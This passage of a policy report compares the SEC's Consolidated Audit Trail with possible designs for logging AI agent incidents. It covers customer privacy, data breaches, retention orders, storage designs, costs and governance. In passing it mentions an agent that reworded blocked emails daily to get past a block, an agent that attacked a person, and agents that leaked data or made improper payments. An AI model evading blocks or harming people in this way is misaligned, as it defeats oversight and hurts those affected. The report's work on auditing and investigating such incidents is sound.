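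They recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request. Incident reports usually contain much less. A report that an agent "sent confidential data to the wrong person" fits all three rows of the table, although each would need a different fix.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, propose a similar list for power grids, vehicles and other critical systems. They define auditability as the ability to reconstruct actions and failures and assign them to people or components. They call for tamper-evident logs of tool use, versioned policies, records of changes to an agent's memory, and clear boundaries of responsibility.

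The market cases suggest two additions. Investigators should be able to question the people who configured the agent and approved its actions, since their reasons may not be in any log. They should also receive logs of similar tasks that went well. Kirilenko and colleagues could tell that high-frequency traders had not changed their behavior on May 6 only because they had data for the three days before. If an agent has reworded blocked emails every day for a month, the cause is unlikely to be something unusual about the last email.

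Deployers also need to preserve evidence quickly. After an incident, they may first want to correct the prompt, update the model or delete the agent, any of which can make a rerun impossible. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A deployer can avoid most of the conflict between repair and investigation by saving a copy of the agent, with its settings, memory and logs, before changing anything. It can then disable the agent immediately while investigators work on the copy.

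## Privacy and security of the stored data

A saved copy of the agent from the email case would contain the customer data that the agent disclosed by mistake. Whoever keeps such copies for investigators also has to protect them. The CAT raised the same problem for millions of investors, and between 2020 and 2026 the SEC dealt with it mainly by removing personal data from the database.

### From names to codes

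The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and social security number. The CAT would store these details separately from the orders. The SEC then shortened the list three times.

| Date | What the SEC changed | Personal details still in the CAT |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Brokers could send a coded value instead of a social security number, and leave out account numbers and full birth dates | Names, addresses and birth years |
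| February 2025 | Brokers could leave out the names, addresses and birth years of people with a US social security or taxpayer number | The same details for foreigners and companies, and old records of everyone |
| January 2026 | Collection ended for all customers, and the processor had to remove the old records | Codes, and a marker for foreign customers |

The 2025 exemption was optional, so a broker could keep sending names to avoid reprogramming its systems. The January 2026 order eliminated the fields themselves. The SEC reasoned that criminals had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get names from brokers fairly efficiently. A criminal with a customer's name, address and birth year might be able to impersonate the customer to a broker. Old records also had to be deleted, because they would attract thieves and become less reliable once brokers stopped updating them.

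The order also ended the reporting of companies' employer identification numbers. Brokers sent these nine-digit numbers in plain text, and a clerk could easily enter a person's social security number, which also has nine digits, in that field by mistake. Large-trader numbers stayed in the CAT after the January order, but the SEC removed them two months later in its cost-cutting amendment.

Deleting the names is a slow process. The exchanges and FINRA planned to hide them from regulators first, then ignore any new ones, then reject reports that contained them. They would delete the old names 9 to 12 months after moving the remaining data, so some may still be in storage in 2027. The order also lets the processor make old details "inaccessible to regulatory users" instead of deleting them. Making them inaccessible would address the objection to surveillance but not the one about theft, since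 a hacker may be able to reach data that regulators can't.

Better Markets opposed the change, arguing that the SEC would find wrongdoers more slowly and that hackers could steal the same personal details from banks and brokers anyway. The SEC conceded that it would find wrongdoers more slowly, but answered that the exchanges and FINRA can control what the CAT holds, even though they can't control what happens at a bank.

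### Getting a name from a broker

Suppose a regulator wants to know who canceled the 200 shares on Exchange Y. She looks up the order's customer identifier and finds two firm-designated IDs, one at Firm A and one at Firm E. Both brokers should have the same name on file, so she needs to ask only one. She sends Firm A its own ID for the account, because the firm has never seen the customer identifier.

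Brokers normally have ten business days to answer a blue sheet request. If an order is placed on June 1, 2026, and the regulator sends her request on June 9, when the linked data is ready, the answer is due on June 24. If the CAT contained customer names, she could look up the customer herself.

The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the delay would rarely matter. SEC staff found that the delay can be considerable but generally does not impede investigations much. Neither gave figures. Two more weeks would have made little difference in the case of Sarao, whom the authorities charged five years after the crash, but they could matter if a suspect is moving money abroad. The request also tells the broker which account the regulator is looking at, which is a problem if someone there is involved in the suspected misconduct.

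Investigations that start from a name are hindered more. A regulator can still search the CAT by social security number, but can't use it to follow up a tip that contains only a name and a city. The SEC acknowledged that regulators might have to change or abandon some inquiries because asking enough brokers would be impractical.

### Two systems instead of one

The CAT was supposed to make the electronic blue sheets unnecessary. In 2016 the SEC expected brokers to report to both systems for no more than two and a half years. The CAT took eight years to complete, and within seven months the SEC began removing the customer details that blue sheets also provide. The New York Stock Exchange says exchanges have gone back to blue sheets to get those details. Regulators also need blue sheets for bonds, which the CAT doesn't cover, and for trades too old to be in it.

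The blue sheets are probably less secure than the CAT was before names were removed from it. According to the Financial Information Forum, one blue sheet response can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of social security numbers in plain text, next to the trades they belong to. The group knew of no control that required regulators to encrypt them in storage. The CAT, by contrast, kept identities and trades apart. Removing names from the CAT therefore moved some of the risk to the older blue sheet system, although that system contains only people a regulator has had some reason to ask about.

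Industry groups want to replace the blue sheets with a request-and-response system, through which a regulator would send account codes and get back the customers' details. The SEC describes two designs:

- **The Financial Information Forum's design.** FINRA would run the system and pass each answer to the regulator who asked, who would store it. The regulator would delete the data when the investigation ended.
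- **SIFMA's design.** The request would go through the CAT's processor to the broker, which would return an encrypted file into the CAT's own protected environment. The regulator would work on it there.

Under SIFMA's version, regulators would hold fewer copies, but names would gradually build up again inside the CAT unless a rule required their deletion. The Financial Information Forum's version avoids this buildup but relies on each regulator to keep its files secure and delete them reliably.

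In March 2026, the exchanges said FINRA was considering how to build such a system. A month later, the SEC asked who should own it, who should pay for it, and whether both requests and answers could be automatic. If a regulator could get any name within seconds, investors would have little more privacy than when the CAT held the names, though a thief would still have to break into the brokers' systems. The SEC also invited comments on whether the privacy risk depends on the extent of automation.

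### The constitutional challenge

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objects to the CAT even if it holds no names. In a 2019 article that Morrison quotes, she asked readers to imagine that every grocery, book and hardware store had to send the government an itemized list of what they bought, and that officials could ask them to explain anything that caught their interest. She also argues that transactions express a person's values, for example when an investor avoids certain industries on religious grounds. Morrison builds a First Amendment argument on this, citing a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring charities to disclose their main donors.

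When the SEC asked for public comment on the CAT in April 2026, Peirce hoped commenters would consider people's right to take part in markets "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". In *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, Lofchie quotes her approvingly and adds that so much data in one place is an incredible target for hackers.

In April 2024 two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, brought a class action against the SEC in Texas. They argue that no statute lets the SEC order the collection of identifying information about every trade. The SEC relies on a 1975 law that directed it to create a national market system. Morrison reads that law as concerning efficient trading and fair competition, not surveillance.

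The plaintiffs also invoke the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer has no Fourth Amendment right to keep the bank's records from the government. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. The SEC maintains that the CAT is within its authority and does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

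*Carpenter* is an uncertain basis for the challenge because the Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in force. But the CAT has two of the features that troubled the Court about location data. It covers everyone, and it lets officials search the past activity of people they did not suspect at the time.

Morrison doesn't think removing names solves the problem. He compares it to police searching every home in an area without a warrant and asking for the owners' names only when they find something. The comparison is stretched, because brokers had to keep order records and show them to regulators long before the CAT. SIFMA's worry about tracking is more specific. A blue sheet request covers one security over a set period, whereas a regulator can also use a customer identifier to find trades unrelated to its inquiry.

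The latest entry in Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*, which tracks the Texas case, is from June 11, 2025, when the SEC asked the court to suspend the suit because changes to the CAT could make it moot. The removal of names weakens the plaintiffs' complaint about identifying information, though they can still argue that a customer identifier can be traced to a person. The November 2026 proposal would go further and rescind the rule they are challenging. But it would also put the data under the SEC's direct control, as Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. Defendants in a new suit could then no longer argue that private organizations run the database.

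### Hackers and insiders

A database that violates no one's rights can still be breached. In September 2017, the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, in 2016. The exchanges were due to start reporting to the CAT less than two months after the disclosure. The hackers got in through a part of EDGAR that companies used for test filings, some of which contained real earnings figures that were not yet public. In 2019, the SEC charged nine defendants and alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million from 157 stolen announcements.

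*Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* (Randall, 2026) describes a more recent case involving an insider, an SEC employee who opened the agency's enforcement files from home without permission and left her adult son alone with them. In May 2025, he posted a screenshot on X about an active investigation. Prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

The files were not CAT data, but the American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, says the case shows what can happen when thousands of people have access. It wants the SEC to abolish customer identifiers for individuals and order an emergency security audit. The association notes that the CAT must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once, though this is a capacity requirement rather than a count of actual users. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it should publish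 how many people use the CAT and for what purposes, which would better inform the debate.

The CAT's rules already require separate access rights for different roles, a second proof of identity at login, encryption, and barriers between an exchange's regulatory staff and the rest of its business. The processor must also log every access to and search of the customer database. The SEC has asked whether AI could find misuse in the access logs, and what would stop a "bad actor" from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Limiting access by role would not stop an investigator who is entitled to search for spoofers from looking up a neighbor. A reviewer might catch this by checking a sample of searches if the log records the case number for each one.

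### Downloads, trading secrets and liability

Professional traders have more to fear from a leak of their order data than from a leak of their names. If a market maker changes its prices in 500 stocks thousands of times a day, someone with six months of its orders could compare each change with what had just happened in the market and work out much of the firm's pricing method. Replacing customers' names with codes doesn't protect the firm, because the data identifies brokers by CRD number, which anyone can look up.

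The firms are particularly worried about bulk downloads, because the exchanges compete with some brokers for trades and a copy on an exchange's own computers is outside the processor's controls. Rule 613 forbids commercial use of CAT data, except that an exchange may use the data it reported itself. In August 2020 the SEC proposed that regulatory staff do most of their analysis in secure workspaces inside the CAT, and that a query made outside those workspaces return no more than 200,000 records. The SEC never adopted the proposal. In April 2026 it was again asking how to control data after a download, and whether the controls should depend on the use of AI to analyze the data.

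The workspaces would have made surveillance less convenient for exchanges that already had their own software and wanted to combine CAT data with other records. But the processor can't see who opens a file once it is on someone else's computer, which makes the access log much less useful.

At the end of 2020, the exchanges and FINRA also proposed capping what they would owe each reporting firm at $500 a year if the data leaked. Brokers objected that they had to hand over the data and had no control over its protection. The SEC rejected the cap in October 2021, partly because it could weaken the incentive to invest in security.

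### What an agent's log can expose

The record of an order in a financial audit trail has a few dozen fields, most of them useful only to traders, while an agent's log can contain anything the agent read. In the email case, that includes the employee's instruction, the customer records, both drafts and the recipient's address. The customers never used the agent and probably don't know that it has a log.

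Logs can also pick up passwords. If an agent opens a settings file to find out why a program failed, the result of that tool call may include the password to the company's database. The logging software stores the result, and everyone who can read the log can then open the database. Unlike a stolen order record, which can't be used to place an order, a stolen agent log may let the thief do whatever the agent could do.

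In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek had presumably collected the logs to run its service, but anyone who found the database could read them without a password.

Deployers can keep some passwords and keys out of the log by having the logging software replace each one with a label such as "database key 3". An investigator can then tell which key the agent used without seeing the key itself. The software can recognize many keys by their format, but it will miss a password that someone typed into an ordinary sentence.

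### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to keep logs that it intends to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they feared that it was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output it would otherwise delete, including output from chats that users had deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most software that uses OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions, or business customers with zero-retention contracts.

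OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June. In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to save new conversations as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. The parties then argued over who could read the saved conversations. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

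The CAT's rules bar private litigants from using its data. Agent logs have no comparable protection, so a log that a deployer keeps for safety investigations could become evidence in an unrelated lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. An incident regulator would have to overcome that incentive, perhaps by limiting the use of records that exist only because of its rules.

### How long developers keep the text

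In late 2025, OpenAI kept the inputs and outputs of business software that used its models for up to 30 days by default, to check for misuse. Anthropic generally deleted them within 30 days, but could keep text it had flagged as violating its rules for up to two years. Google kept inputs and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days. All three offered some business customers zero retention, under which the developer doesn't store the text after responding, with exceptions for legal duties and, in some cases, suspected misuse.

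The terms for consumers differed more. Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. Otherwise, it removed chats from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted them. Google's Gemini app kept activity for 18 months unless the user chose another period.

If a customer complained six weeks after the misdirected email, OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have already deleted its ordinary copy. Under zero retention, the developer would never have kept one. Either way, the deployer's log would be the only record of what the model received and wrote, with no developer's copy to show whether the deployer had altered it. The deployer could instead give the developer a digest of each exchange to keep in place of the text. The developer could later confirm that a log matched its digest, without having been able to read the log in the meantime.

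Zero retention also applies only to the company that offers it. If the agent sends a customer's medical history to an outside search tool, the tool's provider may keep it for years.

### Three ways to store agent logs

Each of the main options has a precedent in the stock market, although applying them to agents is an inference.

| Design | Market precedent | What an investigation would lose |
|---|---|---|
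| A central store of full logs, with names | The CAT as planned in 2016 | Text that deployers cut before sending it |
| Deployers keep logs and produce them on request | Blue sheets | Incidents at companies that nobody thought to ask |
| A central store with coded identities, and names held elsewhere | The CAT since 2026 | Time, and searches that start from a name |

With a central store of full logs, an investigator could follow the misdirected parcel from the retailer to the logistics company in a single search. But the store would contain the prompts, documents and passwords of every participating company, and one break-in could expose them all. Lawyers would tell deployers to send as little as the rules allowed. People with something private to discuss would look for agents outside the system, and the store would have no record of what those agents did.

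If deployers keep their own logs, a thief has to break into each company separately. This arrangement works for an incident like the misdirected email, where everyone knows which company to ask. It would not have helped Shambaugh, who didn't know who was running the agent that attacked him. It would also hide faults that are rare at any one company. If a model update causes one improper payment at each of 200 companies, each company sees only a single odd event. Requesting logs also warns the deployer, which may be the party under investigation, so the logs need the same protections against later changes as brokers' records.

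Coded identities work well for orders because the rest of an order reveals little about the customer, but text can identify a person even when a code replaces the name. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. An agent's log would often be easier to match to a person than those searches, since it may include a signed letter.

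Software can also replace names inside the text with codes. If each person always gets the same code, an investigator could still see that the agent had sent Person 4's records to Person 9. But the codes would hide other evidence. For example, she couldn't tell if the agent had confused two customers because both were called Maria Lopez.

For most agents, a combination of the second and third designs looks best. Deployers would keep the text, encrypted, and a shared index would contain only codes, times, tool names, outcomes and handoff numbers. An investigator could use the index to find the 200 improper payments and then request the text of a few. She couldn't search every company's text for a phrase, so she might miss incidents that look normal in the index, such as an email sent to the right person with the wrong attachment. To look for those, she could ask deployers to search their own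 logs and send her only the number of matches.

The index would still need protection because it would show which companies use which tools and how often. The text could be deleted sooner than the index, perhaps after six months rather than several years, as long as an incident report stops the deletion of everything connected with the incident. The deployer should not hold the only key to the text, because it could then make the evidence unreadable by losing the key. It could deposit a copy of the key with an outside custodian, who would release it only for a named incident and record who asked for it.

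## What the records cost and who pays

Storing an index for years and the text behind it for months costs money, and the SEC badly underestimated the cost of the CAT. In 2016 it expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget that the exchanges and FINRA approved for 2025 was over $248 million, according to the SEC. They later reduced it to about $188 million, according to *The CAT’s New Diet*, a summary by the law firm Katten. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

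Inflation explains part of the gap. In 2016 prices, the 2026 budget is about $118 million, still roughly twice the estimate. The bids behind the 2016 estimates also left out insurance, legal and accounting fees, but general and administrative costs have been only 5% to 7% of the total since 2021.

Sources agree less about the cost of building the system. The SEC puts it at $58.6 million in 2016 prices, within the predicted range of $37.5 million to $65 million. That excludes $72.8 million for the first contractor's system, which the exchanges and FINRA wrote off in 2019. Including it brings the cost to about twice the top of the range. According to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, another law firm summary, build costs "ballooned to $518 million". That figure is close to total spending on building and running the CAT through 2022,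 so it probably isn't for building alone.

### Ten times the planned volume

The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. A 2025 Federal Register notice gives the actual volumes and the cloud computing fees, which are the largest item in the budget. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Fees per billion events |
|---|---|---|---|
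| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1,248 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1,103 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $877 |

Cloud fees were about 70% of running costs in 2024, so the full cost was roughly $1,260 per billion events, about a third of the roughly $3,800 implied by the 2016 estimate. The CAT went over budget because there were more than ten times as many events as expected. At $1,260 per billion, the dozen or so events of the 300-share order cost less than two thousandths of a cent.

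These unit costs depend on how one counts messages. The SEC's March 2026 funding order gives an average of 384 billion messages a day for 2024, or only about 97 trillion for the year. On that count, cloud fees were about $1,400 per billion messages.

Two thirds of those messages were quotes from options market makers. One stock can have hundreds of options, with different strike prices and expiration dates, and their values all depend on the stock's price. If the stock moves by a few cents, a market maker may reprice 500 options on ten exchanges and create 5,000 new quotes without trading anything. The public options feed carried about 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025. Messages about stocks have grown slightly faster than options quotes since 2021, but from a much smaller base.

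Citadel Securities told the SEC that volume couldn't explain the overruns, because the budget was now falling while trading set records. Between 2024 and 2025 the CAT's costs did fall, by 15% after inflation, while every measure of market activity the SEC used rose by at least 21%. Costs depend on volume, but also on what the rules require the processor to do with each record and how long the processor must keep it.

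### The cost of reporting

The CAT's budget leaves out what firms spend preparing, checking and correcting their reports. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the whole industry would spend about $2.4 billion to get ready and $1.7 billion a year after that, mostly on brokers' reporting. If the annual figure is still roughly right, reporting costs several times as much as the database and adds about $11,000 per billion events.

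The figure for reporting costs, the largest part of the cost, is still a ten-year-old forecast, and nobody has published a good update. Brokers asked the SEC to survey firms again before it approved the new fees, but the SEC replied, correctly, that how it divides the CAT's bill doesn't affect reporting costs.

Firms were supposed to recover some of the money as older systems closed. They saved the cost of OATS, but they still have to answer electronic blue sheet requests. The SEC made 5,109 of these in 2024, up from 3,722 in 2014, and expects the number to rise now that customers' names are no longer in the CAT.

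### What the SEC cut

The first large cuts came in December 2024. The SEC's *CAT NMS Cost Savings Amendment Approval Order* (2024) relaxed the requirements for processing, searching and storing options quotes. It also let the processor move raw data and interim copies older than 15 days to cheaper storage. The exchanges and FINRA expected to save $21 million a year, or $16 million in 2016 prices. Costs in 2025 were $26 million lower than in 2024, also in 2016 prices.

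In September 2025 the SEC shortened the storage period from six years to five. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*, data older than three years could go into storage that takes some manual work to search, and options quotes could be deleted after one year. Six months later the SEC allowed deletion of data after three years and of options quotes after six months.

That change was part of a package of seven cuts in March 2026. The savings below are from Katten, and the last column is partly inference.

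| Cut | Claimed annual saving | What regulators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier deletion | $23.5–32 million | Central records for older cases |
| No repeat processing of late reports | $12.5–17 million | Automatic links between late reports and finished order histories |
| Simpler method for customer identifiers | $4–6 million | Little, since the identifiers remain |
| End of an online search tool | $2.5–3.5 million | A convenient way to run small searches |
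| Early order links only on request | $2–3 million | A routine first look at linked orders |
| Later processing deadlines | $1.5–2 million | Time |
| No reports of rejected messages | $0.5 million | Evidence of orders that a firm or exchange refused |

The exchanges and FINRA wanted to let only senior SEC officers request early links. The SEC extended this to all its authorized staff and to regulatory staff at the exchanges and FINRA, which makes the loss much smaller.

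Earlier deletion accounts for about half of the savings and probably does the most harm to investigations. Exchanges must generally keep their own records for five years, so a regulator investigating last year's options trades should still be able to get the quotes. But she would have to collect them from each exchange and put them in order herself, which the CAT was built to avoid. The quotes can be useful evidence because, by the SEC's count, about 20% of options trades involve a market maker's quote.

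The package also caps spending. The exchanges and FINRA now need a plan amendment or an SEC order before adding or changing any function that would materially raise running costs. Routine increases, such as higher insurance premiums, are exempt.

Katten puts the total saving at $55 million to $73 million a year, including lower fees for the processor. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports an SEC estimate of $50 million to $70 million. Both figures use 2025 spending as the baseline. Subtracting them from the 2026 budget of $156 million would double-count some savings, because FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* explains that this budget already assumes nine months of savings from the September 2025 cuts. Subtracting Katten's range from the 2025 baseline of $188 million gives a full year's cost of between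 $115 million and $133 million.

### Who pays for the CAT

The 2016 plan required exchanges, FINRA and brokers to share the cost, but for years no method of dividing the cost took effect. In the meantime, the exchanges and FINRA paid the bills by lending money to the company they had set up to run the CAT.

In September 2023 the SEC approved a fee on each completed trade. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange each pay a third. For off-exchange trades, FINRA pays the exchange's third. The fee depends on the number of shares traded. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that an options contract typically counts as 100 shares, while an over-the-counter share counts as a hundredth of a share because many such shares cost less than a dollar.

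In the example order, 100 shares traded on Exchange X. At early 2025 trading volumes, a budget of $157 million works out to about 0.2 cents for 100 shares. Exchange X, the seller's broker and Firm B would each owe about 0.07 cents. The CAT would not bill Firm A, which dealt with the customer, but Firm B might. Nobody would be charged for the 200 canceled shares, although they created a large part of the data. A spoofer would also pay no fee for its canceled bait orders.

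On July 25, 2025, a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the SEC's approval of this model. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges and FINRA charge their own third to their members, which might leave brokers with the whole bill. It did not object to the division into thirds itself. According to Sidley, sharing the cost was supposed to give the exchanges and FINRA a reason to control it. The court also faulted the SEC for relying on its 2016 economic analysis after actual costs had turned out much higher.

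The ruling took effect on December 1, 2025, by which time the CAT had already stopped sending bills. Its owners warned against assuming they would lend more money once the reserve ran out. On March 16, 2026, the SEC approved nearly the same model with updated costs and two changes. The exchanges and FINRA can't create a new fee to pass on their third of the costs, and the CAT can't bill brokers after March 31, 2028, unless the SEC acts again.

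The first change leaves a large gap, because the exchanges and FINRA can still ask to raise their existing fees. The SEC calculated that brokers would bear 79% of the cost if FINRA recovered its share this way, and 100% if the exchanges did too. (Its dollar figures for the first case give only 76%.) Any increase would have to meet the legal standard for fees, and FINRA has promised not to set up a special CAT fee during the two years. But a general fee increase has many causes, so it would be hard to show that the CAT was one of them.

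The American Securities Association, which had won the 2025 case, challenged the new model in the same court on March 24, 2026.

### What each side considers fair

The association argues that neither Rule 613 nor the 2016 plan authorizes charging brokers at all. Citadel Securities objects more broadly that brokers don't get two thirds of the benefit, already pay for their own reporting, and have no vote on the budget. About 500 brokers would be billed, and Citadel expected the ten largest payers to cover half of the brokers' share.

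The exchanges and FINRA, acting through the CAT's company, answer that brokers cause much of the cost. Brokers handle orders in so many ways that hundreds of reporting scenarios are needed, and they send more late data and corrections than exchanges do. The company also considers it impractical to measure who benefits, and points out that brokers can pass the fee on to customers.

FINRA also opposed the model, though it is a part-owner of the company. It argued that nobody had properly examined alternatives, such as dividing the cost according to benefits received. About 40% of trading volume happens off exchanges, which gives FINRA the largest share of the regulators' third of the cost.

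The complaint about control is the most convincing of these, because people who decide how much to spend should pay some of the expense. The argument about who causes the cost is weaker than it seems, because the fee is charged on trades, while most of the data consists of quotes. A fee on messages would fix that mismatch, but market makers might then quote less, and investors would get worse prices. The exchanges and FINRA conceded that an earlier proposal based on messages might harm liquidity.

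The SEC's November 2026 proposal would end the argument over dividing the cost into thirds by funding the CAT with congressional appropriations, as Legis1 reports. SIFMA supports direct SEC control, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Currently, the exchanges and FINRA set the budget, which takes effect unless the SEC objects. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* (2026) contrasts this with SEC programs, whose funding Congress must approve.

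Congress could also provide too little money. Better Markets wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes over, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control* (2026). Investors may still pay, because fees on securities sales offset the SEC's appropriation.

### What an agent's log would cost

Agent logs have no budget to compare, but their cost can be roughly estimated. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about four characters in English. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *State of AI*, a 2025 study of its traffic, found that the average request had grown to about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 tokens of input.

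If an agent calls the model 20 times to complete a task, and the calls are of average length, the full text comes to 128,000 tokens, or about half a megabyte. In late 2025, Amazon's standard cloud storage cost 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, and its cheapest archive storage cost about 0.1 cents.

| What the log includes | Per task | Per million tasks | Standard storage per month | Archive per month |
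|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 structured entries of 512 bytes | 10 kilobytes | 10 gigabytes | $0.24 | $0.01 |
| Full text, average requests | 0.5 megabytes | 512 gigabytes | $12 | $0.51 |
| Full text, programming requests | 1.6 megabytes | 1.6 terabytes | $38 | $1.60 |
| 50 screenshots of half a megabyte | 25 megabytes | 25 terabytes | $575 | $25 |

The size of the structured entries comes from Bindschaedler and colleagues' measurements of their flight recorder. The number of model calls and the screenshots are assumptions, and a long task could easily need ten times as much storage. But each request usually repeats most of the previous one, so a log that stores only the new text could be several times smaller.

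Even the larger figures are tiny compared with the cost of running the agent. At the late 2025 price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average task in this example would cost about 48 cents, so a million tasks would cost about $480,000 before any discount for repeated text. Keeping the text of all million tasks in standard storage for a year would cost about $140.

Logging doesn't slow the agent much either. In a task with 20 tool calls, where the model alone takes at least 20 seconds, Aegis would add about a sixth of a second and the flight recorder about half a millisecond.

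Other parts of the system can cost far more than storage. Amazon's service for searchable logs charged about 50 cents per gigabyte just to take in the data, or $256 for the text of a million average tasks. Publishing the flight recorder's digests for those tasks on the main Ethereum blockchain would cost almost $1.4 million. The data copies needed for reruns can also be expensive, because a company's database may be thousands of times larger than the log.

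The largest expense would probably be people's time, as it is for the CAT. Engineers have to connect every tool to the logging software, keep passwords out of the log and repair broken links, and someone has to answer investigators' requests. No good figures exist for what this costs deployers.

### Sampling, archives and fuller records

Companies that monitor ordinary software often save money by sampling, for instance by keeping the traces of one request in 100. This works for studying common faults. If a fault affects one task in 1,000, a 1% sample of a million tasks should contain about ten examples. But if a customer complains about a specific email, there is only a 1% chance that the deployer kept the log.

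Sampling leaves fewer complete histories when a task crosses company borders. If the retailer and the logistics company each keep one trace in ten and choose independently, both will keep their half of the misdirected parcel's history in only one case in 100. A marker in the standard trace header shows whether the sender is recording the trace, so the receiver can make the same choice if the header arrives and the receiver trusts it.

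Some deployers wait until a task ends and keep the trace only if something appears to have gone wrong. This practice would have discarded the trace of the misdirected email, because the email tool reported success. At the prices in the table, sampling traces would save a typical deployer a few dollars a month and could destroy the only evidence of an incident. Privacy is a better reason than cost to keep less text.

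Archive storage is a more sensible way to save money. Amazon's cheapest archive costs less than a twentieth as much as its standard storage, but retrieving data usually takes up to 12 hours. An investigator can nearly always wait that long for a log from last year. In September 2025, the SEC chose a similar arrangement for older CAT data, but it later decided to allow deletion instead.

It makes sense to keep screenshots and copies of databases only for high-risk actions, such as payments, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. But an agent may take the decisive step well before the risky one. In the email case, reading the customer records looked harmless until the agent put them in a draft. The logging software should therefore hold everything from a task until it ends, then keep all of it if the agent attempted any high-risk action, including one that a policy check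 blocked. The CAT's decision to drop rejected messages would be a bad example to follow here, since it saved only half a million dollars a year.

### Who would pay for agent logs

A deployer would normally pay for its own log and include the cost in its prices. Tool providers have less reason to pay for the records they keep, because those records mostly help others. The logistics company gains little from storing the retailer's handoff number for several years, but without it the retailer may be unable to show whose agent chose the wrong address. Deployers could pay for these records through their contracts, at least where they have a choice of providers.

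A shared index of coded entries would need joint funding. At the CAT's full cost of about $1,260 per billion events, indexing 20 entries for each of a million tasks would cost about $25. A new index would be much smaller than the CAT and lack its standard formats, but even at 100 times the price, it would cost about a quarter of a cent per task.

The basis for the fee matters more than its size. A charge for each log entry would match the cost of storage, but it would reward deployers for recording less. The CAT's rules specify what brokers must report, so brokers have limited room to do that, but a deployer can often decide whether one action produces one entry or ten. A charge for each task, or a small percentage of what the deployer spends on models, would avoid this problem. The per-task charge would overcharge companies whose agents do short, simple jobs, though at these prices few would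 notice.

Small deployers would notice the fixed cost of connecting their systems, but the vendors that sell them agent software could build the logging in once and spread the cost over thousands of customers.

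## Who builds and controls the system, and how industry resisted

The brokers' complaint that they pay for the CAT without a vote on its budget goes back to the design the SEC chose in 2012. In Rule 613, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, most of them competitors, to write a joint plan for a database, get the SEC's approval, and then build, own and run the system together. They also had to make their member brokers report to it. The SEC paid nothing, though it decided what the system had to do and would be one of its main users.

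This was a natural choice at the time because the exchanges and FINRA already ran OATS and COATS, and they jointly ran the public price feeds under similar plans. But the earlier audit trails were much smaller, and under the CAT, those who could demand a new function were not those who had to pay for it.

### One vote for each exchange

An Operating Committee runs the CAT and generally meets every two weeks. FINRA and each exchange have one vote, so a company that owns six exchanges has six. FINRA complained to the SEC in October 2025 that four groups of exchanges had 21 of the 27 votes. The SEC's concept release lists the members, who divide as follows:

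| Owner | Votes, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| New York Stock Exchange | 5 |
| MIAX | 4 |
| FINRA | 1 |
| Five independent exchanges | 1 each |

Some decisions need a simple majority of 14 votes, and others need two thirds, or 18. The three largest groups have 17 votes in total, so they can pass any majority decision by themselves and need one more vote for the rest. FINRA can't stop them, although it pays more than any exchange and does most of the surveillance across markets. A FINRA subsidiary runs the database, but only as a contractor.

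The SEC has asked whether each group should have a single vote, as in a newer plan for public price data. There would then be ten votes, and the four large groups would hold four of them. But the newer plan gives a second vote to any group with more than 15% of stock trading. If the three largest groups all qualified, the four large groups would hold 7 of 13 votes, still a majority.

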